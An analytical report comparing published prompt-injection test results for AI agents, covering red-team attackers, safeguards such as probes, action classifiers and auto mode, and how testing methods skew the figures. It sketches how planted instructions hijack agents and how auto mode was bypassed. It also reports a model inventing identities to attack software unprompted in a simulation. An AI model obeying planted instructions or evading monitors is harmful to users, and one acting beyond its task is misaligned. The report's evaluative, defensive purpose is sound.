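The gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was also much smaller in the bounty than against the older Shade. In the bounty, the two models tied overall, and their coding rates were 0.1% for Sonnet 5 and 0.41% for Opus 4.8. Against Shade, Opus 4.8 failed more than twenty times as often as Sonnet 5 (7.03% against 0.31% in the June card). Opus 4.8 may have had a weakness that Shade had learned to exploit on earlier Claude models but that the bounty's experts, who didn't know which model they were attacking,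 never found.

### How much help should a test attacker get?

Anthropic describes the rules of its Shade tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the scenarios in the test and gets many attempts at each. The company argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. It calls the stronger attacker a "useful stress test" that doesn't represent the threats it expects in practice.

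Nasr and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows the system and has enough computing power. They want to measure the strength of the defence itself, and a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance stops working once its details become known. They don't consider a defence fundamentally secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. A researcher comparing defences wants to know whether any attacker could get through, while a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed this year. Anthropic is right that 19.47% doesn't measure that likelihood.

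But real attackers can get around both limits that Anthropic mentions. Someone targeting users of a popular coding agent can subscribe to it and practise on their own account. The victim sees nothing until the finished attack arrives, although the developer might notice the practice. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims. If an attacker sent the same text to a thousand users with similar set-ups, a 0.3% success rate would compromise about three of them and a 19.47% rate about 195, with only one attempt per user.

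OpenAI tried something close to this by setting GPT-Red against an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then attacked the real agent and, without needing hundreds of attempts, achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The simulation closely matched the real agent and showed which tools it called. Most criminals would have to build such a simulation themselves.

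Attackers succeed more often when they know how a defence works, but they don't always need to know. Nasr and colleagues tested their search program against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request to check whether it makes the same tool calls. The program succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

Anthropic's argument is strongest on the training scenarios. Shade practises on the 40 scenarios in the test, and real software projects vary far more. Some of the 19.47% must come from familiarity with those 40, and Anthropic published no results on scenarios that Shade hadn't seen. GPT-Red's 84% on unfamiliar scenarios suggests that a well-trained attacker doesn't depend on having seen the test, but it was attacking an older model, GPT-5.1. Gray Swan could measure the effect directly by training Shade on 30 of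 the scenarios and testing it on the other 10.

The harder problem for Anthropic's reply is that permissive rules don't guarantee a strong attacker. The June card for Sonnet 5 contains the same passage about a deliberately permissive threat model and reported a coding rate of 0.31%. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the real risk was even lower. But the attacker was weak, even though it had 200 attempts and knew the scenarios. A better one raised the rate about 65-fold under the same rules.

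A high rate under permissive rules may well overstate the risk to ordinary users. A low rate is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the attacker was capable, such as a high success rate against other current models. The stronger Shade attacker meets that standard, with a success rate of 90.93% against Opus 5. Sonnet 5's rate of 19.47% is therefore more informative than its earlier 0.3%, even though it looks much worse. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on.

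## Browser agents tested with and without safeguards

Anthropic uses Shade to test coding and computer use but has built its own test for browser use. It runs each model with and without the product's safeguards, so the results show how much the safeguards add to the model's own resistance.

### Why browsers are hard to defend

A coding agent works mostly in one project's files, while a browser agent reads content from across the web. If a user asks a browser agent to find a cheap kettle, it may read a product description, a dozen customer reviews and several adverts, and a stranger could have planted an instruction in any of them.

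The agent is also logged in as the user. A bank or mail service generally can't tell the agent's clicks from the user's, so it lets the agent do whatever the user can. Browsers normally keep websites separate, so code on the kettle shop's page can't read the mail open in the next tab. But an agent that sees both tabs can copy text from one to the other, so a planted instruction can get around this protection.

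As with pasted text, the agent can't ignore every instruction, because it needs some of them to do its job, such as a note on how to enter a date or which button confirms a booking.

### Probes, action classifiers and auto mode

Anthropic puts two kinds of safeguard around the model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes its prompt injection probes as "lightweight detectors trained on internal model representations". A model converts the text it processes into long lists of numbers, which it uses to compute what to write next. A probe is a small program trained on examples to detect patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany injected instructions.

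While probes check incoming text, an action classifier checks the model's proposed tool call and blocks it if it looks dangerous. In the example of the email with hidden text telling an agent to forward a month of messages, a probe has to recognise that text, but the action classifier can miss it and still detect that an agent that was asked for a summary is about to send private mail to an outside address.

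Auto mode combines the two. It has been the default in Claude Code since mid-August 2026, replacing the prompts that asked a person for approval, as the security blogger wunderwuzzi explains in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). It therefore adds an automatic check but removes a human one. Comparing auto mode with no safeguards doesn't show whether it is safer than having a user read each approval request, though many users presumably click through without reading.

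Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat the two layers independently. The protection this gives depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. For example, if the probes missed 20% of attacks and the action classifier missed 10%, 2% would get past both if the misses were unrelated, but 10% would if the probes also missed everything the classifier missed. Some overlap seems likely, because an instruction that fits naturally into the user's task is harder to spot when it arrives and leads to a less conspicuous action. Anthropic's browser results give only the layers' combined effect, so they don't show how large the overlap is.

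### The September 2026 test

For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic used 110 web environments that it had kept out of training. Professional red teamers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. It chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack, in a screenshot or in the page text. A program inside each environment checks whether the attack worked.

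Every model ran with thinking on and at high effort in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product whose agent can control the browser. Each had ten attempts per environment, or 1,100 in all.

| Model | Without safeguards: attempts | Without safeguards: scenarios | Auto mode: attempts | Auto mode: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
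| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

The 2.64% for Fable 5.1 represents 29 successful attempts, all in ten of the 110 scenarios. In those ten, attacks worked about 29% of the time. Anthropic checked the successes by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

Claude Cowork always runs probes, even when auto mode is off, so nobody can use it in the configuration that produced the 2.64%. Anthropic turned the probes off to compare the raw model with its safest configuration. Customers who haven't switched on auto mode have the probes but not the action classifier. The table has no column for this setup, but its risk presumably lies between those of the two configurations tested.

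The table also doesn't show how often auto mode stops legitimate work. Measuring that would require a second set of pages without attacks. Anthropic did consider false positives in coding, where Opus 4.8 with safeguards did slightly worse than Opus 4.7. It defended the newer model as a better trade-off between robustness and false positives.

Red teamers found the browser test's attacks by adapting to Opus 4.7, so for every later model the test works like a fixed collection. Anthropic called the test "adaptive" in July, but that describes only how the attacks were found. Anthropic's week-long bounty for Opus 4.8 included four browser scenarios in which people attacked the models live, but the Claude models ran without their product safeguards. Neither test let an attacker work against auto mode.

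### From the 2025 pilot to Fable 5.1

Anthropic's browser results since 2025 do not necessarily show progress. When the company piloted its Chrome extension that year, it reported that 23.6% of attacks succeeded without mitigations, in 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 3.70% for Opus 5 and 2.64% for Fable 5.1.

The failure rate rose in the first step of that sequence, but the test had changed, so the increase doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 was worse than the models in the 2025 pilot. Anthropic introduced its current browser evaluation with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and made it harder whenever new models stopped failing. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate near zero on the previous version. Anthropic then had professional red teamers find new attacks in more complex web environments, and the same model failed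 31.5% of the time.

Anthropic's figures of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them are shares of attempts with thinking on. They count only injections that the model saw, because models take different routes through a website and some never reach the page with the attack. By scenario, the figures are 62.8% without safeguards and 3.9% with them, out of 129 environments.

| Model, thinking on | Attempts without safeguards | Attempts with safeguards |
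|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% |

The safeguards removed 98% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 but only about half of those on Sonnet 4.6, so a developer can't assume that a safeguard will help one model as much as it helped another. One possible reason for the difference is that a probe reads the internal state of one particular model, so a probe that works well on one may work poorly on another.

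Thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in this test. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking on and 17.8% with it off. In the Shade coding test, thinking had the opposite effect on the same model, cutting the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03%.

The Opus 5 card, in July, kept the 129 environments but changed the safeguards, comparing the model without safeguards to the model with auto mode on. No attack succeeded with auto mode on, while 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, across 11 environments.

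Both cards report that 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards. With auto mode, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded (0.08%), compared with 0.5%, or six or seven attempts, under the earlier safeguards. Auto mode therefore seems to have improved on those safeguards, though so few successes are weak evidence of how much.

The September tests used 110 environments, down from 129, and included fallbacks. Without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 3.70% to 2.09% for Opus 5 and from 0.93% to 0.28% for Sonnet 5. The largest drop was for the model that Anthropic sells as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 in July, in 71 scenarios, and 6.04% of the time against Fable 5 in September, in 18 scenarios.

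Removing environments can't explain that. Even if Mythos 5 had failed in all 19 of the missing environments, 52 of the 71 where it failed would have remained, nearly three times the 18 in the September results. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 probably didn't cause it either, since that model had itself failed 31.5% of the time. Anthropic must have changed something else about the environments, the harness or the settings, but its description of the September test doesn't identify the change. Fable 5.1's 2.64% can be compared with the other results in the September table, but with few results outside it.

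These results also cannot replace a test of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, because a newer model can be much easier to hijack than its predecessor. In the 129 environments, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Mythos Preview and five times as often against Mythos 5, the more capable model that followed it.

### What zero successes can show

With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a test of that size can miss a rare event. The usual upper bound is the highest rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

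If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.27%. But the ten attempts in each scenario are no more independent than repeated runs of one refusal prompt. Without safeguards, successes were strongly clustered. If Fable 5.1's 2.64% success rate had applied equally to every attempt, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only ten. Counting each scenario as one observation raises the upper bound to about 2.7%, although this bound is on the share of scenarios in which ten attempts would produce at least one success.

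Fable 5.1's zero successes with auto mode on are also weak evidence about auto mode, because only 29 attempts had succeeded without it. In July, about 380 attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without auto mode and none with it. For Opus 4.8, auto mode cut successes from about 400 to one. These two results are stronger evidence that auto mode blocks nearly all of the attacks in this collection.

Across the July and September tables, auto mode faced roughly 13,400 attempts on five models, and three succeeded. All three succeeded against Opus 4.8, two in runs that tested it directly and one in a Fable 5 session that had fallen back to it. Anthropic reran the same environments for each model and setting, so the attempts included at most a few hundred distinct attacks.

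Both upper bounds also hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. The red teamers wrote their attacks to fool Opus 4.7, and an attacker who studies auto mode would write different ones. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in Claude Code with auto mode on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. By the same calculation, the upper bound would be about 0.4%, or 4% if each scenario counts only once. But wunderwuzzi then built an attack aimed at that configuration, and it succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

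*0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the attack, points out that both results are correct. Trajectory Labs measured how often a particular set of attacks worked, while wunderwuzzi looked for an attack outside that set. Rerunning the original 72 scenarios any number of times would not have found it.

### When an older model answers

Requests flagged by Fable 5.1's cyber classifier fall back to Opus 4.8, and those flagged by its biology classifier can fall back to Opus 5. In September, Anthropic enabled these fallbacks in its prompt injection tests for the first time, so that the results would match what users encounter.

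The fallbacks greatly affected the Shade coding results. The numbers in brackets are how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one success in the attacker's 200 attempts.

| Model, thinking on | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
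| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 2.42% (20 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |

Against the older attacker, the attack success rate in the Fable 5.1 test was about 9.3%, roughly thirty times Sonnet 5's 0.3%. However, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how many requests each model answered (0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 9.3%).

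So the 9.26% mostly measures Opus 4.8. The same thing happened to Fable 5, with 99% of its requests going to the older model. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without fallbacks in July, the attack success rate was 0.45%, so fallbacks raised the rate for the same underlying model about twentyfold. A safeguard against malicious users made the product easier for a third party to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

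These attackers were also better prepared for Opus 4.8, because Gray Swan had trained the older version of Shade against its close relatives, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. A fallback therefore moved the request from a model the attacker had never trained against to one similar to those it had. Fallbacks made no visible difference on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, whose attacks came from human competitors. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that a fallback model answered and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

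With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests fell back from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from one of these requests and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered, which implies a success rate of nearly 89% against Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1's result of zero out of 2,826 is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the classifier determined which requests reached the model. In an invented example, half of all attacks are blatant and fool every model, while the other half are feeble and fool none. If the classifier sends all the blatant attacks to the older model, that model always fails and the newer one never does, even though the two are equally vulnerable. The real classifier detects signs of hacking, which a planted instruction to harm a codebase is quite likely to show, so the requests left for Fable 5.1 may have contained the weaker attacks.

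The older attacker had no successes in nine scenarios, which covered 1,800 attempts, so all 369 of Fable 5.1's own answers could have come from scenarios where the attacker failed against both models. The stronger attacker failed completely in only two scenarios, or 400 attempts. If each request corresponds to one attempt, as the totals suggest, at least 2,400 of Fable 5.1's 2,826 answers against the stronger attacker came from scenarios where that attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 therefore resisted attacks in settings that weren't inherently safe, though its requests could still have contained milder attacks than the ones that fell back.

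Running the same attacks with the blocking classifiers off would settle the question. Anthropic published such a result for Mythos 5 in July, but it now requires outside evaluators to keep those classifiers on as part of tighter security for external testing. Gray Swan therefore can't run the comparison, although Anthropic could run it in-house. Another option would be to give Opus 4.8 the exact requests that Fable 5.1 answered. If Opus 4.8 failed on many of them, Fable 5.1's perfect record would be much more informative.

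Fable 5.1 appears resistant but not immune on the other surfaces. In the browser test without safeguards, 11% of attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 and 5% to Opus 5. Of the 29 successful attempts, 20 were against Opus 4.8, one was against Opus 5 and eight were against Fable 5.1 itself. Based on the rounded shares, the success rate was about 17% for attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for those that stayed with Fable 5.1. In computer use, one of Shade's two successes came through the fallback model.

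Which model failed hardly matters to someone choosing a product, because Fable 5.1 customers get the fallbacks too. The combined rates therefore describe what they would face from that attacker. Many of Anthropic's products also run probes, so 2.05% and 12.80% are closer to what these customers would face than 9.26% and 56.87%. But the combined rates could change even if the model didn't. A cyber classifier with fewer false alarms would leave more requests to Fable 5.1, and the measured rate might fall sharply. Organisations approved for Mythos 5.1 with relaxed cyber safeguards would presumably see fewer fallbacks as well, and the coding results don't show how their agents would perform.

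The 30-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 against the stronger attacker has a similar explanation, as Anthropic attributes nearly all of it to fallbacks. But unlike Fable 5.1, Fable 5 also failed on some requests it answered itself.

### The error in the thinking settings

The September card also corrected earlier Shade results. Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" although they used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think. Anthropic had changed the default in its API so that models would think unless a request turned thinking off, and Gray Swan's tests had left the setting blank.

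The correction shrank one of the improvements reported in July. Anthropic had written that the attack success rate in computer use without thinking fell from 6.21% for Opus 4.8 to 0.39% for Opus 5, a sixteenfold improvement. The corrected rate for Opus 5 was 3.57%, less than a twofold improvement. Fallbacks probably didn't cause the increase, because Opus 5's rate with thinking fell from 0.54% in the first card to 0.18% in the second.

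In coding, the effect of the error is harder to isolate. Opus 5's rate without thinking rose from 0.41% to 3.61%, but its rate with thinking also rose, from 0.56% to 2.68%, because 57% of requests now went to Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and its rate fell from 0.29% to 0.15% after the correction.

The mislabelled runs also show how much Shade's results vary. Both of Opus 5's coding runs in July used some form of thinking, so they were nearly the same test. Attacks succeeded about 45 times in one run and 33 times in the other, and the number of scenarios with at least one success was 13 in one and eight in the other. A five-scenario gap between two models may therefore reflect variation between runs rather than a difference between the models.

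Gray Swan's error concerned Shade, which Anthropic doesn't use for its browser test, but the browser results contain a separate inconsistency. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 in Claude Cowork succeeded 4.30% of the time with thinking off. In September, Anthropic wrote that users can't disable thinking in Claude Cowork and reported results only with thinking on. The product may have changed over the summer, or the July runs may have used thinking after all. Until Anthropic clarifies this, the 4.30% figure is weak evidence of how Opus 5 behaves in a browser without thinking.

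## What developers and outside testers publish, and whether the figures can be compared

Outsiders could spot that inconsistency because Anthropic publishes its settings, the number of attempts and separate results for each surface. Other developers test for the same two threats but count different things, so most of their percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's. The closest comparison available is on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, for which both Anthropic and OpenAI published results in September 2026.

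### GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% and Claude Opus 5's 4.8%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, two days after Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. The table combines OpenAI's indirect prompt injection (IPI) results with those from Anthropic's July and September cards.

| Model | Published by | Attacks in the benchmark | Protections | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
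| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September | 1,804 | Probes off, fallbacks on | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, September | 1,804 | Probes off, fallbacks on | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September | 1,810 | "Safeguards-enabled" | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | Anthropic, September | 1,804 | Unknown | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September | 1,810 | Not specified | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July | 1,130 | Unknown | 20.0% |
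| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic, July | 1,130 | Unknown | 16.5% |

The two September versions differ by only six attacks and draw on the same rounds of the competition, so it is reasonable to compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 4.8%. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, though it doesn't list them, while Opus 5 ran without its probes. This difference should have helped Astra.

The gap of 3.7 percentage points is still small. Both rates are averages across scenarios, and if OpenAI's version also had 37 of them, a single scenario in which attackers always got through would add 2.7 points. One or two weak scenarios could therefore account for the whole gap. Opus 5 is probably the more resistant of the two to these attacks, but its results against the stronger version of Shade show that it isn't safe against better ones.

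How much more vulnerable one model is than another also changes with the attacks used. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on the July version but less than six times as vulnerable on the September version.

Figures that one company publishes about another's model need more caution. Gray Swan apparently accessed the other developers' models through their public interfaces, where a tester can't see which safeguards are running or whether the developer has updated the model since launch. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

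According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer documentation, Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models have a check for prompt injection in computer use, but it is off by default. A tester who leaves it off measures a less protected agent than a customer who turns it on would have. It isn't clear whether the default setting affected the 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, since the benchmark may not use Google's computer-use tool.

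Anthropic also has an interest in its competitors looking bad. There is no sign that this distorted Sol's result, because OpenAI's own figure for Sol, on the later version of the benchmark, is worse than the one Anthropic published.

### OpenAI's own injection tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced three models in July. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI added prompt injection results in early August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that direct attacks succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time.

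Both figures come from automated tests built on GPT-Red. The attacker in the direct test may be the customer, so the indirect figure, which is about 75 times higher, is more relevant to a company that lets an agent read its staff's email.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones on the same tests. The success rate of indirect attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold improvement. On the IPI benchmark, the improvement from Sol to Astra was only about threefold.

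Part of the difference may come from the units. OpenAI averages its internal results "per defender query", which appears to count each response from the attacked model as one trial. The IPI figure covers 15 attempts, so it falls more slowly if the model remains very vulnerable in a few scenarios. OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the internal test probably resembles Astra's training more closely than Gray Swan's attacks do. OpenAI had an attacker that played no part in training write half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks, but it describes no such split for prompt injection.

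A per-query rate is also a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. If every query carried the same independent 0.21% risk, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be lower if successes were clustered, which readers can't tell from the average.

OpenAI's internal test and the IPI benchmark rank the GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. On OpenAI's test, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the July version of the IPI benchmark, Sol had the lowest rate, at 20.0%, while the other two were at 30.4% and 43.9%. The small gaps in OpenAI's test could be noise, but a buyer with only those figures would have had no reason to pay more for Sol to get better resistance to injection.

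OpenAI reported another test under alignment, although it closely resembles indirect prompt injection. During a browsing task, the agent could find a simulated message board where a third party had posted instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of everyday risk. Depending on the test, Sol's failure rate was 3.77%, 27.0% or 52%.

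OpenAI has retired two other injection tests, one on connected services and one on search and function calls, because recent models had saturated them. Its earlier reporting also gave less detail by agent surface. VentureBeat pointed out in early 2026 that the GPT-5.2 card included injection benchmark scores but, unlike Anthropic's card of that February, did not give separate injection success rates for each surface.

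### Safe completions instead of refusals

For malicious use, OpenAI measures the rate of "safe completions", meaning responses and actions that don't break its policies. An agent could score well by refusing a task or by doing only the harmless part of it. Anthropic reports a refusal rate, and it is unclear how that rate counts an agent that does only the harmless part. A model with a 90% refusal rate may therefore behave quite differently from one with a 90% safe completion rate.

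The prompts also differ, because Anthropic's staff chose the ones it uses, while OpenAI's agent tests contain conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. In some of these conversations, the model can act through services connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists requests for help with planning violent attacks and committing fraud as examples.

OpenAI built its main test set around real cases that its existing models handled badly. Using real cases avoids having to guess what users ask for. But a new model will tend to beat its predecessors on this set even if it is no safer overall, because the set leaves out cases that the older models got right and the new one might get wrong. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent average use, and the same caution applies to comparing models on this set.

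OpenAI's most detailed figures for computer and browser use measure accidental harm. OpenAI put agents in imitation workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counted unauthorised purchases, leaked data and similar harm. Sol caused harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, which are on by default, cut these rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. The tasks were designed to provoke mistakes, but the user was honest and no outsider planted instructions, so these rates can't be compared with Anthropic's injection rates for computer and browser use.

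Astra's results don't automatically carry over to its successor either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the card's highlights that OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

### Google and Meta

Google organises its safety reporting by type of harm. The misuse chapters of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. The section on safeguards reports tests of how well they cover dangerous requests and withstand jailbreaks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. These results don't show a customer whether a browser agent would help someone stalk a neighbour, because that request belongs to none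 of these fields.

Google has described its defences against prompt injection more fully than their results. When it built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash, it said it had trained the model against targeted injection attacks. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* objected that Google had published no research or red-team results to support this. Google had published research on defending earlier Gemini models in 2025, but an agent's resistance can change a lot from one model to the next. The 9.2% figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from Anthropic's card and covers coding, tool use and computer use, so it can't replace a test of a Gemini 4 browser agent.

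The 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark has the same weakness as Google's result, because Anthropic published it and the safeguards are unknown. It also comes from the July version of the test, which is smaller and apparently easier, so it can't be ranked against Astra's 8.5%.

### What outside testers do

Gray Swan is the outside tester most directly concerned with prompt injection. It runs the competitions, builds the IPI benchmark from the winning attacks, trains the Shade attack program and tests unreleased models for developers. This gives it more relevant experience than most, and without it Astra and Opus 5 would have no test in common. Gray Swan is independent of any one developer's model team, but not of the developers as a group, because they sponsor its competitions, and Anthropic and OpenAI present its findings in their system cards. A company that disliked a result could presumably leave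 it out.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, so it is more independent of the companies. However, much of its published work on Astra concerns a different question. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test AISI ran before release with the model's cyber classifiers off. AISI gave Astra a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI system simulated everything Astra interacted with.

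Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to win the trust of their developers. OpenAI reports such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. No user had asked for an attack, and no third party had planted instructions to carry one out. The test therefore belongs with alignment evaluations rather than those for malicious use or prompt injection, even though the damage could look the same to a victim.

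AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) comes closer to testing malicious use. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and tested whether they could find their own way into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Like Anthropic's influence simulation, this measures a model's capability rather than how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

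The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own prompt injection tests in a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, the center could test them and publish the results without the developer's permission. However, the models were already public, so the evaluation could not affect the decision to release them.

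Outside testing before release depends on what access the developer gives and how long it lasts. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way, because the time was short and the model was often aware that it was being tested. AISI could not finish some of its planned agent tests.

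Better access can help outside testers find weaknesses before release, as an example from biology shows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the same model: one with full safeguards, one with the biological classifiers off, and one with neither those classifiers nor safety training in biology. SecureBio, a testing organisation, got access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and released the model on 17 November.

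Testing only the finished product would have missed this problem, because every version with full safeguards refused the requests. The fix is harder to judge, because a perfect score on the tasks that exposed the weakness doesn't show that the model would refuse similar tasks it hasn't seen. The same arrangement would suit prompt injection, where testers need the model with and without each layer of safeguards to find out which layer blocks attacks. Anthropic's rule that outside evaluators must keep Fable 5.1's blocking classifiers on makes that comparison harder.

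### What the law requires

At first, developers published these reports under voluntary promises. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, which critics called a breach of commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. California and the European Union have since turned some of these promises into rules, but the rules focus on disasters.

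California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, places the most duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

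An agent that forwards a month of someone's email to a stranger falls far below that threshold, as do most of the tasks in Anthropic's malicious-use tests, such as writing fake testimonials and compiling files on private individuals. A developer could comply with the act without publishing how often prompt injections succeed.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it that summer, though the Act still applies to the company. For the most capable models, signatories must evaluate four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They report the results to the AI Office. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to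 be safe.

The headings in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon match these four risks almost exactly. Anthropic's influence simulation also contributes to the compliance framework that covers its legal duties. Prompt injection isn't on the European list, though it can matter to a listed risk, for instance if an attacker hijacks coding agents to break into other systems. The Code doesn't require an attack success rate for each surface. The public also sees less than the regulator does, because signatories send their full reports to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

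### Has anyone published a pass mark?

Developers have published numerical thresholds for some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI compares its models with human experts on four biology tests. On the test about solving problems in virology experiments, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78% on that test and exceeded the thresholds on three of the four, so OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and applied the matching safeguards.

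A developer can still release a model that crosses such a threshold, but under different conditions. Astra also reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Google takes a similar approach in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), identifying levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further mitigations and then preparing those mitigations.

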